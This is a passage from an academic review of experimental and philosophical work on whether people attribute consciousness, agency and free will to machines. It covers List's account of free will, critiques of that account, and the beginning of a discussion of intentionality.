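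The missing experiment could use Sal, who would notice the wallet and return it in every version. The stories would differ in how well he reasons, whether he has experiences and whether he chooses between options. To isolate intelligence, it would be better to compare two versions of Sal that both consider keeping the wallet, one with the reasoning ability of a young child and the other with that of an expert. Comparing a Sal who follows a fixed rule with one who weighs the consequences would also change whether he chooses. Two levels of each capacity would make eight stories, and about 550 participants would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an overall effect as small as the one in the student study.

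Participants should also say whether they believe the description of Sal, since their answers can reveal little about the capacity it describes if they don't. Half of them could read about an alien instead of a machine. Nahmias and colleagues report that most people seem to assume that aliens are conscious and have free will, but that robots are neither conscious nor free. If intelligence affected judgements about aliens but not about machines, people's assumptions about programming would probably explain the difference.

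The most informative version is the Sal who chooses but has no experiences. If people attribute free will to him as readily as to a Sal who chooses and feels, consciousness mattered in the earlier experiments mainly because people took it as a sign that a machine can choose. If they still don't attribute free will to him, they require consciousness as well as choice. A difference between their judgements of the childlike Sal and the expert Sal would be the first direct evidence that intelligence independently influences these judgements.

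## How judgements of agency and of consciousness affect each other

People who read that a robot is conscious tend to credit it with more free will. People may also credit something with feelings because they take it to be an agent. Someone who sees a beetle stop at the edge of a table and turn back may feel that it noticed the drop and was afraid, before asking whether beetles can be afraid.

### Eyes, movement and interaction

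Arico, Fiala and colleagues (2011), in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*, propose that categorising something as an agent automatically inclines people to attribute conscious states to it. On their "AGENCY model", people put a thing in this category when they notice simple cues such as eyes, distinctive movements or interactive behaviour. As Adleberg explains, they can do so without supposing that it reasons about what to do or has any morality.

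According to the model, categorising something as an agent is typically enough to incline people to attribute conscious states to it, and they typically feel no such inclination otherwise. An inclination is weaker than a judgement. For example, a viewer of Heider and Simmel's film may feel that one triangle is angry while knowing that triangles have no feelings.

Arico and colleagues measured response times to detect inclinations that people resist. Participants saw 120 pairings of an entity with a property, such as "feels pain" or "made of metal", and had two seconds to accept or reject each one. If people automatically classify insects as agents, someone who denies that an insect feels pain must first overcome an inclination to say that it does, which takes time.

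Participants attributed pain, happiness or anger to insects in 70 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for plants and 6 percent for both vehicles and moving natural objects. Movement alone is therefore not enough to prompt these attributions. Participants took longer to deny these states to insects than to vehicles or moving natural objects.

The difficulty of the questions could also explain the slow denials. People usually take longer over hard questions, and whether insects feel pain is a much harder question than whether a lorry is happy. Plants are also a problem for the model. They have no eyes and rarely seem to interact with anything, yet Björnsson and Shepherd report that participants were slower to deny conscious states to plants than to vehicles and moving natural objects. People may hesitate over anything alive, whether or not they see it as an agent.

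### Why robots are a difficult case

Gray and colleagues found that people rate frogs high on experience and low on agency. This finding is compatible with the model, which uses "agency" in a thinner sense. A frog lacks the self-control and morality that Gray and colleagues counted as agency, but it has eyes and jumps away when someone approaches, so it is an agent in the thin sense. God and robots are harder to explain, because respondents credited them with more agency than experience. Adleberg suggests that the survey's short description of God, which mentioned no movement or behaviour, did not lead respondents to categorise God as an agent in the thin sense.

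Adleberg argues that people override the inclination to see an agent as conscious when the agent is a robot. A customer who met R2-D2 from *Star Wars* in a coffee shop might feel strongly that it was an agent, because it moves around, beeps in reply and has a camera like an eye. She would still conclude that it has no feelings, because she knows that robots are mechanisms. A barista who had never heard of robots would probably think it was conscious.

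Fiala, Arico and Nichols, in *On the Psychological Origins of Dualism*, extend the model to two processes. Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, describes these as a fast, automatic "low road" that responds to the cues and a slow, deliberate "high road" that can overrule it. This would explain why participants denied that the simple robot Jimmy felt pain, even though it moved about and carried out instructions. In a later study, people still denied it when Jimmy had a monitor showing a face with changing expressions.

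If people overrule the inclination because they believe robots have no minds, they should also deny that Jimmy sees. Fiala and colleagues tested this by asking participants to tick every statement that seemed right. Of 25 participants, 7 ticked "Jimmy saw green", compared with 16 of 28 who ticked the same statement about Timmy, an ordinary human. But only half of those 28 ticked that Timmy "detected green", although he had just picked out the green box, so the list may have discouraged people from ticking statements they believed.

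Sytsma repeated the experiment and then improved the list in stages. The share who said Jimmy saw rose from 42 percent in the first repetition to a clear majority in the last, which left out "detected". So when people reflect, they seem to deny that robots feel pain but not that they see. Sytsma thinks this is compatible with the AGENCY model, because the common belief that robots cannot feel pain or emotion would override only some of the inclinations the cues produce.

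The reply protects the model but makes it hard to test with ordinary questionnaires, because participants who attribute pain to a robot can be said to have followed the cues, and those who deny it can be said to have overruled them. A speeded test would be more informative. Experimenters could show people the same robot with and without eyes and measure how long they take to deny that it feels pain. The model predicts that they will take longer when the robot has eyes, even if they deny its pain every time.

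### Determinism lowers judgements of consciousness

Björnsson and Shepherd looked for an effect of agency on people's considered judgements. In their first study, participants attributed much less consciousness to a humanoid machine whose behaviour was deterministic. But the statement they rated covered consciously making decisions as well as seeing colours and experiencing emotions. Participants might have rated it lower only because they thought a deterministic machine cannot decide anything.

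The second study therefore left decisions out of the statement. Its 79 participants still rated the deterministic machine 2.71 out of 7 on average and the indeterministic one 3.98, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. In the third study, 300 participants also rated several aspects of the machines' agency. Some read about determinism, and others about whether scientists could predict and control what the machines did.

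| The machines... | Deterministic | Indeterministic | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deliberate and make choices | 2.33 | 4.06 | 3.59 | 4.26 |
| have free will | 1.96 | 3.38 | 2.91 | 3.90 |
| are morally responsible | 2.23 | 3.50 | 3.27 | 3.51 |
| act on beliefs and desires | 2.54 | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.69 |
| know right from wrong | 2.64 | 3.41 | 3.47 | 3.62 |
| are conscious | 3.08 | 3.71 | 3.56 | 3.38 |

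Determinism lowered every rating in the table, but it lowered consciousness least, by about a third of a standard deviation. Even the indeterministic machines scored below the neutral point of 4 for consciousness. Participants therefore tended to deny that either kind of machine was conscious, and denied it somewhat more firmly for the deterministic ones.

The last two columns help show whether attributions of free will are a stand-in for attributions of consciousness. When scientists could control the machines, participants attributed about one point less free will to them, but almost the same amount of consciousness. The reported figures imply that the 95% confidence interval for the effect of control on attributed consciousness runs from a decrease of about 0.4 points to an increase of about 0.7. There may therefore be a small effect, but a drop in attributed consciousness could hardly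 explain a one-point drop in attributed free will. People can evidently change their minds about whether a machine is free without changing their minds about whether it is conscious.

Björnsson and Shepherd also asked whether determinism affects judgements of consciousness directly or through judgements about agency. They compared many possible causal diagrams, which differed in which judgements influenced which others, and scored each by its BIC (Bayesian Information Criterion), which rewards a close fit to the data and penalises complexity. By a standard approximation, the difference between the best scores favoured, by about 6 to 1, diagrams in which some judgement about agency directly affects the judgement of consciousness over those in which only determinism does, which is moderate evidence that the effect runs through judgements about agency.

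The most likely intermediate judgements concerned free will, deliberation and knowing right from wrong. The analysis could not determine whether participants denied the machines consciousness because they thought them unfree, or the reverse. It found strong evidence that judgements of consciousness affected judgements about whether the machines acted on beliefs and desires. So even though the experiment manipulated agency, some of the influence seems to have run from judgements of consciousness to judgements of agency.

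These conclusions assume that the diagrams include every important influence, but they omit a plausible one, which is how simple the machine seems. Someone who pictures the deterministic machine as a simple device that always does the same thing may give it low ratings for everything. Björnsson and Shepherd suggest that the machine may have seemed simplistic. They also acknowledge that participants may have used one general impression of agency to answer all the questions about it, in which case the small differences between the answers would be mostly noise.

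They present their result as support for the AGENCY model, but it better supports a different link between agency and consciousness. The machines behaved almost exactly like human beings in every version, so they would have displayed the same cues whether or not they were deterministic. Participants' beliefs about how the machines' behaviour came about did change, and those beliefs concern a much richer notion of agency than the one that eyes and movement are supposed to trigger.

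### Corion the assistant

To find out whether people infer feeling from agency or agency from feeling, experimenters need to vary the two separately. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, by Janet Pauketat, Daniel Shank and colleagues, does this for autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) and sentience. The researchers began with three pilot studies of 374 US adults in total.

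In the first pilot, 124 people explained "autonomy" and "sentience" in their own words. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second pilot, 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each. Autonomy included self-control, making one's own choices and changing one's goals. Sentience included emotions, self-awareness and human-like intelligence, with most emphasis on feelings such as pain and pleasure. Free will appeared under both. The third pilot, with 150 people, tested the descriptions for the main experiments.

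Those descriptions concerned Corion, a fictional assistant that calculates and searches for information. The first experiment varied only Corion's autonomy. Some of the 254 participants read that Corion acts independently and can turn itself on at any time. In their version, a breeze cools the room one day, and Corion turns itself on, gives up its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat instead. The others read that Corion can never turn itself on and stays off when the breeze comes. Everyone then read that Corion's boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime.

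These participants were not told whether Corion could feel anything, but those who read about the autonomous Corion rated its sentience about 30 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 (*d* = 1.30). In the second experiment, 256 people read either that Corion had senses and moods and took intense pleasure in the breeze, or that it had no such capacities and felt nothing. Those who read about the sentient Corion rated its autonomy about 37 points higher (*d* = 1.64), although they were not told whether it was autonomous.

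In the third experiment, 741 participants read about Corion, which was described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. A fourth experiment, with 1,451 participants, repeated this without the words "autonomy" and "sentience", in case those labels had influenced people. The table shows how much each trait affected ratings of the other. The effect sizes for the last two experiments are approximate conversions from the test results.

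| What participants read about | Effect of autonomy on perceived sentience (*d*) | Effect of sentience on perceived autonomy (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only (experiment 1) | 1.30 | Not tested |
| Sentience only (experiment 2) | Not tested | 1.64 |
| Both traits (experiment 3) | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Both traits, without labels (experiment 4) | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The effects in the last two experiments account for a small share of the variation. Partial eta squared was about .02 for the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience, and between .04 and .05 for the effect of sentience on perceived autonomy.

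### Filling in what the story leaves out

The obvious explanation is that participants in the first two experiments filled in missing information. Participants who knew only that Corion was autonomous guessed that it could feel, but when the story said whether it could, participants mostly went by that.

The figures may overstate how much people infer beyond what they are told. The autonomous Corion turns itself on when the temperature drops, which implies that it can detect the temperature, and the sentience questions included whether Corion can "perceive with their senses". Some participants may therefore have drawn the right conclusion from the example. The study also had no group that read nothing about Corion's autonomy, so the 30-point difference could have arisen because autonomy made Corion seem more sentient, or because an assistant that cannot turn itself on seemed unusually lifeless.

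The small effects in the later experiments also need careful interpretation. If a story states that Corion has no moods or emotions, asking about its feelings comes close to testing reading comprehension. Participants may have reported what the text said without being convinced that an assistant could act so independently and feel nothing. But their answers do show that they understood this combination well enough to judge independent action and feeling separately.

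Further support comes from how threatening participants found AI. Autonomy made AI in general seem more harmful in every experiment that varied it, though the effects were small. Sentience did so only in the second experiment (*d* = 0.32), where the story didn't mention autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that those participants assumed a sentient Corion would also be autonomous, and found the autonomy threatening. When later stories specified how autonomous Corion was, sentience no longer made AI seem more harmful. But the third experiment took place after ChatGPT had changed news coverage of AI, which could also explain the difference.

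Autonomy and sentience each made participants more concerned about how people treat AI. In the fourth experiment, participants were least concerned when Corion had neither trait, and they were not clearly more concerned when it had both than when it had one. Autonomy did not affect support for banning advanced AI in any experiment, while the effect of sentience was inconsistent. Sentience had a larger average effect (*d* = 0.90) than autonomy (*d* = 0.70) across all outcomes and experiments.

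People also infer autonomy from sentience more readily than sentience from autonomy. This fits their experience, since nearly everything they know that feels also moves about and pursues its own ends. A robot vacuum cleaner, however, moves around by itself, and most people think it feels nothing. Pauketat and colleagues note that a sentient AI without autonomy is the hardest combination to imagine. Their best example is organoid intelligence, which uses brain tissue grown in a laboratory.

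People may make these inferences partly because they associate free will with both concepts. If they think that a sentient being has free will, and that having free will is part of being autonomous, they will expect a sentient assistant to set its own goals. The pilot did not test this. However, participants listed free will both with making one's own choices and with emotions and self-awareness, which makes it less likely that free will is a stand-in for either concept alone.

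### Awareness with and without consciousness

The word "awareness" is useful for studying how these judgements affect each other, because it can describe either what a system does or what it experiences. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) define it as the ability to process, store and use information for goal-directed action. In this sense, a delivery robot that stores the location of a blocked pavement and plans a route around it is aware of the obstacle, whether or not it experiences anything. They argue that researchers can evaluate awareness in artificial systems more easily than consciousness.

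*Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems* reports four studies, with 719 participants, of how the British public uses the word "awareness". Participants read about humans and machines whose sensitivity to their surroundings was low, medium or high. They rated awareness in the first study, consciousness in the second, both in the third, and awareness alongside something non-mental in the fourth.

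Participants gave higher awareness ratings to humans and machines that were more sensitive to their surroundings, as we would expect if people judge awareness by behaviour. But when the question about consciousness appeared alongside the one about awareness, the machines' awareness ratings stopped rising beyond a certain level, and participants rated a highly sensitive machine as less aware than an equally sensitive human.

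The study interprets this as a switch between two ways of thinking. By default, people attribute awareness to whatever behaves as if it were aware, but the mention of consciousness makes them think of something that machines by their nature cannot fully have. A simpler possibility is that the second question changes how participants understand the first. The word "aware", like "sees red", can refer to either detection or experience, and next to "conscious" it may suggest experience. Participants could then give the machine a lower rating because they are answering a different question, even though their opinion of it has not changed.

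On either interpretation, participants did not think a machine's responsiveness was enough to attribute to it everything they attribute to a human. This fits the idea that people overrule their inclinations about robots, though here a single extra question may be enough to make them do so. It also makes it harder to tell the public that a system is "aware" in the sense of Meertens and colleagues, since readers may hear a claim about experience as soon as someone mentions consciousness.

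### One concept, two concepts or a default

People have at least two concepts for agency and consciousness, since they can change their judgement of one without changing their judgement of the other. Control by scientists lowered judgements of free will but not of consciousness, and participants could rate Corion as highly autonomous while accepting that it felt nothing.

The concepts could still be linked by meaning, as "widow" is linked to "married". Nobody who understands the words will accept that a woman is a widow but has never been married. Or people could infer one from the other by default, as they assume that a bird can fly until they learn that it is a penguin. The Corion experiments favour a default inference. The carry-over between the traits was large when the story didn't mention one of them, but it shrank by roughly three-quarters or more when the story specified both. If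 autonomy implied sentience by definition, participants should have found the autonomous, unfeeling Corion contradictory, and its sentience ratings should have stayed much higher.

Some people may hold a stricter view, like the participants who thought a non-conscious Sal made no sense. A little carry-over between judgements of agency and consciousness remained even when Corion's traits were explicit. Averages cannot show whether everyone weakly connects the two or a minority insists that they go together.

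A default would also help explain a puzzle about "zombies", creatures physically identical to human beings but without any experience. Many philosophers think they can conceive of a zombie, yet some find that the idea never becomes quite clear. Björnsson and Shepherd speculate that imagining a zombie means first imagining an agent, which prompts the thought that it is conscious, and then suppressing that thought. The difficulty would then come from a habit of thinking of agents as conscious. Whether the habit also reflects a real connection between agency and consciousness depends on what agency and consciousness are.

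If participants read only that the purchasing program has feelings, many will probably assume that it also sets its own goals, and they might attribute more free will to it because of that assumption. To isolate the effect of the feelings, experimenters have to state in the story what the program can choose.

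## Free will defined without consciousness

Readers of Shepherd's story tended to deny that the non-conscious Sal acted of his own free will. List defines free will without mentioning experience, so a machine like Sal could have it. He starts from distinctions that courts already draw. A judge treats an adult who signs a contract in normal circumstances as having acted freely, but not a sleepwalker who injures someone. The judge does not ask whether the signer could break the laws of nature or chose her own character. List concludes that free will consists of ordinary abilities that the signer has and the sleepwalker lacks.

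### The three conditions

On List's account, an entity has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: it can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
3. Causal control: its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

List counts any representation of how things are as a belief, and any representation of a target or ranking of outcomes as a desire. The purchasing program's delivery records and stock forecast could therefore be beliefs, and its target of never letting the production line stop could be a desire. The program meets the first condition if these states explain its behaviour better than a mechanical account does. List thinks a chess computer fails this test.

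The second condition is closely related to the first. If the staff say that the program dropped the supplier to protect the line, they assume that it could have done something else, such as send a final warning, and that it compared the options in light of its goal. List argues that every such explanation presupposes a choice, as when an economist explains why a shopper bought one basket of goods rather than another.

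For the third condition, suppose the program reviews the late deliveries, adopts the goal of replacing the supplier, and then cancels the contract. The goal is the difference-making cause of the cancellation if two counterfactuals are true:

- If the program had not had this goal, it would not have cancelled the contract.
- If it had had this goal in other, similar circumstances, it would also have cancelled.

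Engineers could test both counterfactuals. They could delete the goal from a copy of the program and see whether the copy still cancels the contract, then restore the goal and run the copy an hour later or on a different server. If a corrupted file had triggered the cancellation, the contract would have ended even without the goal, so the first counterfactual would be false.

The exact electrical state of the computer also fails the first test. If one irrelevant charge had been different, the computer would not have been in that exact state, but the program would still have cancelled. List makes the same point about people, using the example of raising his arm in a committee meeting. His intention to vote "yes" explains why he raises it, whereas the precise state of his brain includes too many details that made no difference.

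The program works only because the staff gave it a job. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that such machines do not act on their own and are better understood as partners in a collaboration that humans start, supervise and manage. In reply, List argues that a system needs to meet the conditions only while it is choosing. A hibernating animal is still an agent, although its agency is dormant for months.

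### Open options in a deterministic machine

The second condition seems to exclude any program that runs deterministically, since its present state allows only one next step. Some philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism therefore drop the condition. List keeps it and argues that a deterministic machine can still have open options at the level of agency.

He distinguishes a system's micro-state, which includes the state of every circuit, from its macro-state, which includes only what matters when describing it as an agent. Suppose the purchasing program is deciding whether to cancel the contract or send a final warning. It has three documents in memory, and the one it happens to read first determines its choice. The table shows four of its possible micro-states.

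| Micro-state | Order of documents in memory | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Forecast, apology, contract | Cancels |
| B | Forecast, contract, apology | Cancels |
| C | Apology, forecast, contract | Sends a warning |
| D | Apology, contract, forecast | Sends a warning |

In all four micro-states, the program has the same information, the same goal and the same two options, so they all realise the same macro-state. Only one action is possible given the micro-state, but both are possible given the macro-state, so the program is deterministic at the micro level and indeterministic at the macro level. These claims are consistent because each concerns what is possible given a different description of the program's state.

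The actions that can follow from a macro-state do not depend on what anyone knows, so this definition does not confuse freedom with ignorance, even though anyone who knew the order of the documents could predict the outcome. A stronger objection is that openness in this sense is very common. A spinning coin can land either way if we describe it only as spinning, even if the result is already physically determined. List can accept this because the coin fails the other two conditions for free will.

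A purchasing program that scores its options and always takes the highest-scoring one is a harder case for List. If its macro-state includes the scores, only one action can follow from that state as well. List's remarks about predictable people suggest a reply. He always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, as his friends can predict, but he could still order wine. Similarly, he thinks that when Martin Luther allegedly said "I can do no other", Luther could have renounced his criticism of the Church, though only by abandoning his values. So an option can be open to an agent even if everything it values counts against taking it. If the program cannot depart from its scores, it is unclear whether it has alternatives in this sense.

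*Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) avoids the problem by requiring an agent to respond to reasons, rather than to have alternatives. Porter gave moral dilemmas to language models set to produce the same output for the same prompt, then added complications such as personal relationships and social pressure. Porter counts the models' revised judgements as a form of free will. However, Block's table of stored replies would also give different answers to different questions, so revised answers alone are weak evidence that a system weighs reasons. Porter's criteria also include "psychological discomfort" at one's own inconsistencies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that these systems lack consciousness.

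### Choosing without feeling

List argues that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. To show that it is not necessary, he uses the zombie, which has no experiences but would still meet all three conditions, since it would have goals, choose between options and control its actions. To show that it is not sufficient, he imagines a passive subject that has experiences but cannot choose or control anything.

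In humans and other complex animals, free will and consciousness may always occur together. List regards this as a contingent fact, like all the animals in a field being brown. He prefers to define each concept separately and then investigate how they are related. He accepts that the connection would be necessary if agency required consciousness, as some philosophers believe.

The zombie example shows that List's definition does not require experience, which was already clear from its wording, but not that the definition is correct. Someone who thinks free will requires feeling will deny that the zombie has free will. List's comparison with companies supports the definition more independently. Economists explain what firms do by their goals and options, and List argues that suitably organised firms meet his conditions. Anyone who accepts that a manufacturer freely chose to let a program do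 its ordering, without supposing that the manufacturer feels anything, already uses a concept like his. A critic could reply that the freedom belongs to the managers, who do have feelings.

### Voyager and the drone

In 2025 the philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela argued that some AI agents already meet List's conditions. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, his examples are Voyager, which uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. Martela claims that the "best (and only viable)" explanation of their behaviour is that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He calls this functional free will and does not claim that either system is conscious.

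Martela decides what the drone Spitenik does, so it can illustrate what the definition implies but cannot show that any machine meets it. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* says Spitenik has the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. The argument needs to establish, among other things, that those aircraft make choices.

Voyager is better evidence. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) gives the agent's long-term goal as "discovering as many diverse things as possible". *Voyager* (2023), the paper that introduced the agent, describes an automatic curriculum that develops as the agent explores. Voyager therefore works towards tasks that nobody specified in advance, which is a good reason to explain its behaviour by its goals.

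It is harder to show that no other explanation is viable. For example, Voyager might follow the usual advice for new players whatever its goal. To rule this out, researchers could change the long-term goal to building a safe shelter and see whether Voyager stops exploring. They could then restore the original goal and put Voyager in an unfamiliar world. These experiments would test List's two counterfactuals, and they should be easy to run because Voyager's goal is written in ordinary language.

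How much Martela has to show also depends on the version of List's test. The first version, from late 2024, required that viewing the system as an agent that chooses be "explanatorily indispensable". The final version requires only good explanatory reasons for viewing it that way. Voyager plausibly meets the final version's standard, but Martela's phrase "only viable" commits him to something close to the first.

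Martela proposes to decide whether a system has free will by observing it and asking whether free will is needed to explain what it does. *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) argues that judging whether an AI system is an agent requires looking at its architecture as well as its behaviour. Block's conversation machine also supports this point.

Martela told ZME Science that if something meets all three conditions, "we can't but conclude that it has free will". That is true if List's definition, which Martela adopts, is right. Martela makes a reasonable case that Voyager pursues goals, but the main objections are to the definition.

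### Whether a free agent has to care

Nahmias and colleagues argue that a free agent must be able to care, which List's conditions do not require. They draw on three philosophers. P. F. Strawson tied freedom and responsibility to emotions such as resentment, gratitude and guilt, which people feel in response to the goodwill or ill will others show them. Harry Frankfurt held that free agents guide their conduct by what they really care about. On Chandra Sripada's account, a person's cares are her ultimate motives, from which many of her other desires derive. She wants to keep them and would feel a loss if they changed, and her emotions depend on how the things she cares about are faring. Someone who cares about children in Sudan, for example, is liable to despair when their situation gets worse.

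Nahmias and colleagues combine these ideas into an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. A free agent must be able to care about its choices and how they turn out.
2. Caring about something requires emotions that respond to how it fares.
3. Emotions have to be felt.
4. Therefore a free agent must be capable of conscious experience.

In this argument, ranking outcomes is different from caring which one happens. The purchasing program ranks a stopped production line last. If an engineer reversed the ranking overnight, the program would work just as hard the next morning to stop the line, and it would not miss its old goal. A manager who cared about the factory would be appalled at the prospect of such a change in herself. If nothing matters to the program, it has no stake in its choices, and it seems odd to call them free in the way the manager's are.

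The argument requires only the capacity for emotion, so it allows for people who act freely while feeling little. An exhausted tenant signing a lease, for example, may feel little but still has that capacity.

The third premise is more vulnerable. Sripada defines caring by the role it plays in a person's psychology, and a machine might have states that play much of that role. It could have ultimate goals, resist attempts to change them, and turn all its attention to anything that threatened them. Nahmias and colleagues acknowledge that Sripada does not explicitly make consciousness essential to caring, but suggest that he takes it for granted. They find it hard to imagine a creature that cares but has no experience. This may be because caring requires experience, or because every creature we know to care is also conscious.

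Other philosophers describe freedom in terms that a machine without feelings might satisfy. Dennett (1984) imagined non-conscious creatures with the capacity to evaluate themselves rationally and respond to reasons, and suggested that freedom depends on this capacity "whether or not it amounts to consciousness". Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, asks what would be enough to make Artemis, a being who might be an alien or a robot, autonomous. He starts from her ability to direct her behaviour by rational reflection, which may include identifying with some of her desires and rejecting others. The purchasing program as described does not reflect in this way, but a designer might be able to add that ability without giving it feelings.

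### Whose goals they are

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that List confuses functional autonomy with the stronger freedom that responsibility requires. Functional autonomy is the ability to pursue a goal flexibly without anyone intervening. The stronger freedom includes the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. Voyager chooses its own tasks, but its designers gave it the overall goal of discovering diverse things. The purchasing program can replace a supplier, but it cannot decide that keeping the line running is not worth the cost. On this view, both have functional autonomy but not free will.

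The critique appeals to the philosopher Robert Kane, who holds that free agents must be the ultimate source of their own ends. List considers this kind of demand too strong if it means controlling everything that shaped one's character, because no human could meet it. Children do not choose their first values, but people can later reject values they grew up with. The critique's requirement is closer to this ability than to complete self-creation. The requirement is reasonable, and List's conditions do not include it.

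The critique also argues that revising one's goals in light of values requires consciousness, because valuing something involves feeling. This step depends on the argument from caring and has the same weakness. A program could in principle detect a conflict between two of its ultimate goals and give one up without experiencing anything. The two sides dispute whether it would then be acting on values.

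The critique also misdescribes List in two ways. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List defends free will as an emergent higher-level phenomenon, but the critique claims that he rejects emergence, the idea that a whole can have real features that its parts lack. It also claims that he equates free will with access consciousness, although his three conditions do not mention consciousness.

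The practical worry is that developers will escape blame by claiming that the system made the decision. List answers by separating free will from moral responsibility. He treats free will as a concept for describing and explaining behaviour, and responsibility as a moral notion that also requires the capacity for moral thought. A dog may choose between two paths without being blameworthy. So even if the purchasing program has free will, that does not make it responsible for ruining a supplier or excuse the manufacturer that put it in charge of contracts.

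Martela also regards free will as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility. Yet Aalto University presents his work with the warning that responsibility "may move from the AI developer to the AI agent itself". This gives some support to the concern raised in the critique about how people will use the term, but it doesn't undermine List's distinction.

### Whether free agents need real chance

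Briegel and Müller (2015), in *A Chance for Attributable Agency*, raise a problem that applies to all agents, including a cat that knocks a book off a table. If the world is deterministic, the laws of nature and events long before the cat was born guaranteed that the book would fall. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen developed this into the consequence argument. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past, neither of which is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either.

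If the world is indeterministic, a different problem arises. Suppose God returned the world a hundred times to exactly the state it was in just before the purchasing program made its choice, and the program cancelled the contract in seventy of the replays and sent a warning in the other thirty. The cancellation then looks like a chance event with a probability of 70 percent, and it is hard to see what the program contributed.

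Briegel and Müller know of no successful answer to the consequence argument, but they do not try to refute the view that agency is compatible with determinism. They think physics gives excellent reasons to believe that the world is indeterministic, so they try to show that an agent can use chance. For example, cells reliably build proteins from molecules that move at random, and an animal is harder to catch if it dodges unpredictably. In their model, projective simulation, the agent's memory is organised so that random events can play a useful part in what it does. They claim that the outcome can then belong to the agent even though it was not bound to happen.

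They also distinguish real randomness, such as radioactive decay, from the numbers an ordinary computer generates by a deterministic rule. List's account makes this difference hard to detect at the level of agency. If God returned the deterministic program in the table to the same micro-state a hundred times, it would do the same thing every time. If God restored only the macro-state each time, and the four micro-states were equally likely, it would cancel about fifty times. A program that used radioactive decay to choose between the two actions with equal probability would produce the same pattern. Its beliefs and goals would explain its behaviour as well as the deterministic program's explain its own. It would be strange if adding a radioactive source turned a tool into an agent.

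A defender of the consequence argument will reply that the order of the documents was fixed before the program began to consider its options, and that this order was not up to the program. List would answer that what is up to an agent must be described at the level of agency, and descriptions at that level do not include the order of the documents. List's view captures how people use "could have done otherwise" when they explain behaviour, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks freedom requires that even the complete state of the world leave the future open.

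List's kind of openness also shares a difficulty with real chance. In the table, nothing the program believes or wants explains why it cancelled instead of sending a warning. List could reply that the program's goal still makes the cancellation intelligible, since cancelling was a sensible way to protect the line, even if a warning would have been too. Briegel and Müller could say the same about an agent whose choice involves real chance.

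### Facts and definitions

Parts of the dispute concern facts about particular systems that engineers can check, such as whether deleting a goal would have saved the contract, whether the program can depart from its scores, and whether it can revise its ultimate goals. Physicists are better placed than philosophers to determine whether the world is indeterministic. It is much less clear how anyone could discover whether a system might play the full role of a caring agent while feeling nothing, but this too is partly a question about what experience does.

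Other parts of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose the purchasing program meets List's three conditions, runs deterministically, feels nothing and cannot change its ultimate goal. List would credit it with free will and Nahmias and colleagues would not, even though they could all make the same predictions about its next action. *Free will as structured unpredictability* (2026) adds another definition, which requires free choices to go beyond deterministic prediction. List rejects this requirement because his order is still his choice even if his friends can predict it.

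The best definition depends partly on its purpose. List's is meant to help explain the behaviour of people, animals, companies and machines, while the one in the 2026 critique is meant to pick out those who could be answerable for what they do. Ordinary usage does not clearly favour either. Lam and Yeung found that people see free will mainly as choosing in line with one's goals without coercion, which fits List's definition, but the judgements about Sal fit his critics' view.

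The choice of definition can still have practical effects. If the supplier sued, the manufacturer might tell the court that the program had cancelled the contract of its own free will. In List's sense, that could be true and would not affect the manufacturer's liability. In the critics' sense, the claim would imply that the program had the kind of freedom that blame requires. The manufacturer would then have to show that the program could question the goals it was given and, if Nahmias and colleagues are right, that it cared about them.

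## Whether a machine's states are about anything

On List's account of free will, beliefs and desires are representations, so a machine can have them only if its states can be about something. If nothing in the purchasing program is about the supplier, the program cannot have decided against that supplier. It may still have ended the contract, as a falling branch can end a phone call by bringing down the line.

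### What aboutness involves

The philosopher Franz Brentano introduced the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874. He observed that whoever loves must love something, and that whoever judges must affirm or deny something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that mental states are directed at things other than themselves and that these things have "intentional inexistence", which may mean that they exist in the mind or that they need not exist at all. He also held that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality. If he was right, showing that a machine's states are about something would also show that it has a mind.

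A state can be about something that does not exist. For example, the purchasing program might keep a file on a supplier that a fraudster invented. How a state represents its object also matters. Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, but someone who does not know this can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. Similarly, if the program lists one firm under both its old and new names, it might cancel the contract under the old name and place an order under the new one. To explain this, the staff would need to know how the program represented the firm as well as which firm it represented.

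### Borrowed meaning

A map of California is about California because people make it and use it to represent California. The philosopher John Searle calls this derived intentionality. He thinks human beliefs have original intentionality, which does not depend on anyone's interpretation. In passages quoted in *Searle on As-If Intentionality & Linguistic Meaning* (Murphy, 2014), Searle insists that derived intentionality is real, since a map can represent a place correctly. But he thinks it is only a metaphor to say that a carburettor "knows" when to enrich the fuel mixture.

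Philosophers who think that only minds have intentionality can use this distinction to explain how a book's sentences are about things although the book has no mind. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *intentionality as the mark of the mental* notes that they can say the sentences get their meaning from the author and readers. The program's delivery records might be about the supplier in the same way, because the staff read them as records of that firm. Searle devised his Chinese room thought experiment to show that running a program cannot by itself give a computer intentionality that does not come from people.

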